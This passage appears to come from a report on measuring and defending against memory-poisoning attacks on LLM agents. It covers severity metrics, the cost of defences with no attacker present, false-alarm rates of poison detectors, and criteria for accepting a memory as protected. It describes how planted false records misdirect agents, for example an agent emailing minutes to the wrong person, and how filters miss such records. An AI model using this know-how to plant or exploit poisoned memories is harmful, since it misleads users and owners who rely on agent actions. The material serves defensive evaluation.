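The percentages apply only after an attack has reached the memory, because the benchmark supplies the manipulated material itself. In the evidence cases, invented records outnumber true ones three to one. The benchmark also counts only decisions that the model got right both with no memory and with a clean memory, so each model's rate covers a different set of decisions. The records describe outcomes in words, so the benchmark doesn't test how models would respond to a false numerical score such as 0.9.

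### Measuring how much harm an attack does

A success rate gives a misdirected payment the same weight as an unwanted hotel recommendation. Zou and colleagues measure severity instead. They run each task with a clean memory and with a poisoned one, and check the result against a list of requirements. The loss $L$ is the share of requirements that the agent failed to meet, and the severity is the average difference:

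$$\text{severity} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{poisoned}} - L_{\text{clean}}\big].$$

In one task, the agent has to email a client a summary and the minutes of a meeting. Three checks cover the recipient, the summary and the attachment. With the poisoned memory, the agent sends the right material to the wrong person, so it fails one check and the loss rises from 0 to 1/3.

The researchers then took a fixed set of plausible false changes to a memory and chose among them by three rules:

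| Rule for choosing the change | Attack success | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.6% | 0.683 |
| Highest success rate in earlier runs | 75.3% | 0.696 |
| Highest severity in earlier runs | 71.3% | 0.783 |

Choosing attacks by success rate raised that rate by 17.8 percentage points but severity by only 0.013, while choosing them by severity raised severity by 0.100. Testing a defence only against the attacks that succeed most often may therefore leave out the most harmful ones. The effect is moderate, though, because even random changes caused a severity of 0.683. The comparison also has no confidence intervals.

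An attack can also have a success rate above zero without doing any harm. Zou and colleagues count a success when the agent completes a task with the clean memory and fails it with the poisoned one. If an agent fails 10% of tasks at random, two runs with identical memories would produce an attack success rate of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. In their tests on GPT-4o, an adapted version of MINJA had a success rate of 13.6% on one benchmark, but its severity was −0.097, with a margin of error of 0.104, so it caused no detectable harm overall.

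One weakness of the measure is that it normally gives every requirement equal weight. Sending confidential minutes to a stranger lowers the score by 1/3, and so does forgetting the attachment. An owner should weight each check by how much harm its failure would cause.

Severity makes it possible to compare a defence's benefit with its price. Against the researchers' own attack, a combination of provenance checks, confirmation and auditing reduced severity from 0.479 to 0.210. It also reduced performance on ordinary tasks by 0.059. If the two scales are comparable and a share $\pi$ of tasks involves poisoned memory, the defence pays for itself when

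$$\pi > \frac{0.059}{0.059 + (0.479 - 0.210)} = 18\%.$$

Few agents face that much poison. But if a failure an attacker causes does 50 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to 0.4%. The same defence could therefore be worth using for payments but not for looking up figures.

### What a defence costs without an attack

A defence can achieve a low attack success rate by making the memory useless. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) therefore measures how much accuracy remains under attack, using an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company builds. Plainly worded false statements, at 1.2% of the stored memories, cut accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. The system's content filter, which caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, rejected none of the 360 false statements.

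The system also ranks memories partly by how trustworthy their source is. At the default setting, this made no detectable difference. A much heavier weight on the source raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most memories from untrusted sources were honest. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the agent retrieved none of them, and accuracy fell to 4%. A test bank should therefore include useful records from untrusted sources, or a defence that blocks all such sources will look excellent.

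*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacker. One defence uses a language model to judge each retrieved memory and drops those the model rates as untrustworthy. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but because the agent retrieved ten per question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. In a blind audit of 50 drops, the memory's content justified only two.

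Accuracy didn't reveal the problem. It rose by 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8), probably because an agent with ten memories can often answer correctly without one of them. An agent that retrieves only two episodes has fewer others to rely on, so the owner should count withheld records as well as wrong answers.

In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to the defence, but 2.9 of those points came from running the defended and undefended agents on different models. In the new version, accuracy on one conversation changed by 9 points under a defence that never rejected anything. Both agents should use the same model, and the owner should repeat each test several times.

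### When most alarms are false

Suppose a bank of 10,000 records contains 10 poisoned ones. A detector catches 95% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It raises 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alarms on average and 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 99.9} = 8.7\%.$$

The result depends heavily on how common poison is:

| Poisoned records in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
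|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49.0% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 80 | 96.0% |

The last row has the same share of poison as the question-answering bank in the MemAudit tests. More than nine in ten alarms on a real bank can be false even if the detector looks almost perfect in such a test.

If the software deleted every flagged record, it would remove about 100 honest records along with nine or ten poisoned ones. Under the precision threshold given for score checks, deleting them helps only if removing one poisoned record does more good than losing 10.5 honest ones does harm. There would also be a 40% chance that at least one poisoned record remained, assuming the detector misses records independently.

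Automatic deletion is therefore reasonable only for checks that almost never flag legitimate records. For 90% of the alarms to be correct in this example, the detector can flag no more than about one legitimate record in 10,000. A check for missing signatures might meet that standard if the software signs every legitimate record, but a check for unusual embeddings won't.

For other alarms, the software can demote the record and prevent the agent from relying on it for payments or other irreversible actions until someone has reviewed it. A legitimate record can then be restored to its earlier rank. At five minutes each, 109 alarms take about nine hours to review. Grouping them by source should shorten the work, because checking one uploaded document can resolve eight alarms.

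A second check can shorten the list before a person sees it. If its error rates matched the first check's and its mistakes were independent, about ten records would fail both checks, and nine of them would be poisoned. To keep the mistakes independent, the second check should use different evidence, such as the log of the original run.

### Criteria for accepting a memory as protected

The criteria below are a judgement based on these studies, not an established standard. The numbers are starting points, and the owner should tighten them where a failure would do more damage.

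| Criterion | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Access | The tests cover every write channel, with the access a real attacker could get |
| Memory bank | The tests use a copy of the real bank and target both well-covered and rarely covered subjects |
| Duration | After each planting, the agent does at least 20 more tasks and keeps writing to its memory |
| Adaptation | The attacker knows the defence and revises the attack using feedback, and the owner judges by the worst result |
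| False records | The tests include invented successes, one-sided selections of true records and sets of records that do harm only together |
| Stages | The results give separate rates for storage, retrieval and action, and the share of runs affected |
| Serious harm | The agent takes no irreversible action for the attacker in 300 varied runs |
| Usefulness | Without an attack, accuracy falls by less than 5 percentage points even at the worse end of the 95% interval, and honest records from untrusted sources remain usable |
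| Repair | The owner can find and neutralise a planted record and everything derived from it, and the attack then fails |

A defence that never fails in 300 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. That is too high for an agent that makes thousands of payments, so the agent also needs a fixed rule outside the model, such as a list of approved accounts that nothing in memory can change.

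A pass applies only to the combination of model, retriever and storage policy that the owner tested. In *MemoryDojo*, the same adapted instructions affected 46% of later tasks on Letta with GPT-5.6-Luna and 5% with GPT-5.4-mini. On Memora, they affected 30% with GPT-5.6-Luna and 49% with GPT-5.4-mini. The owner should therefore repeat the tests after changing any part of the combination.
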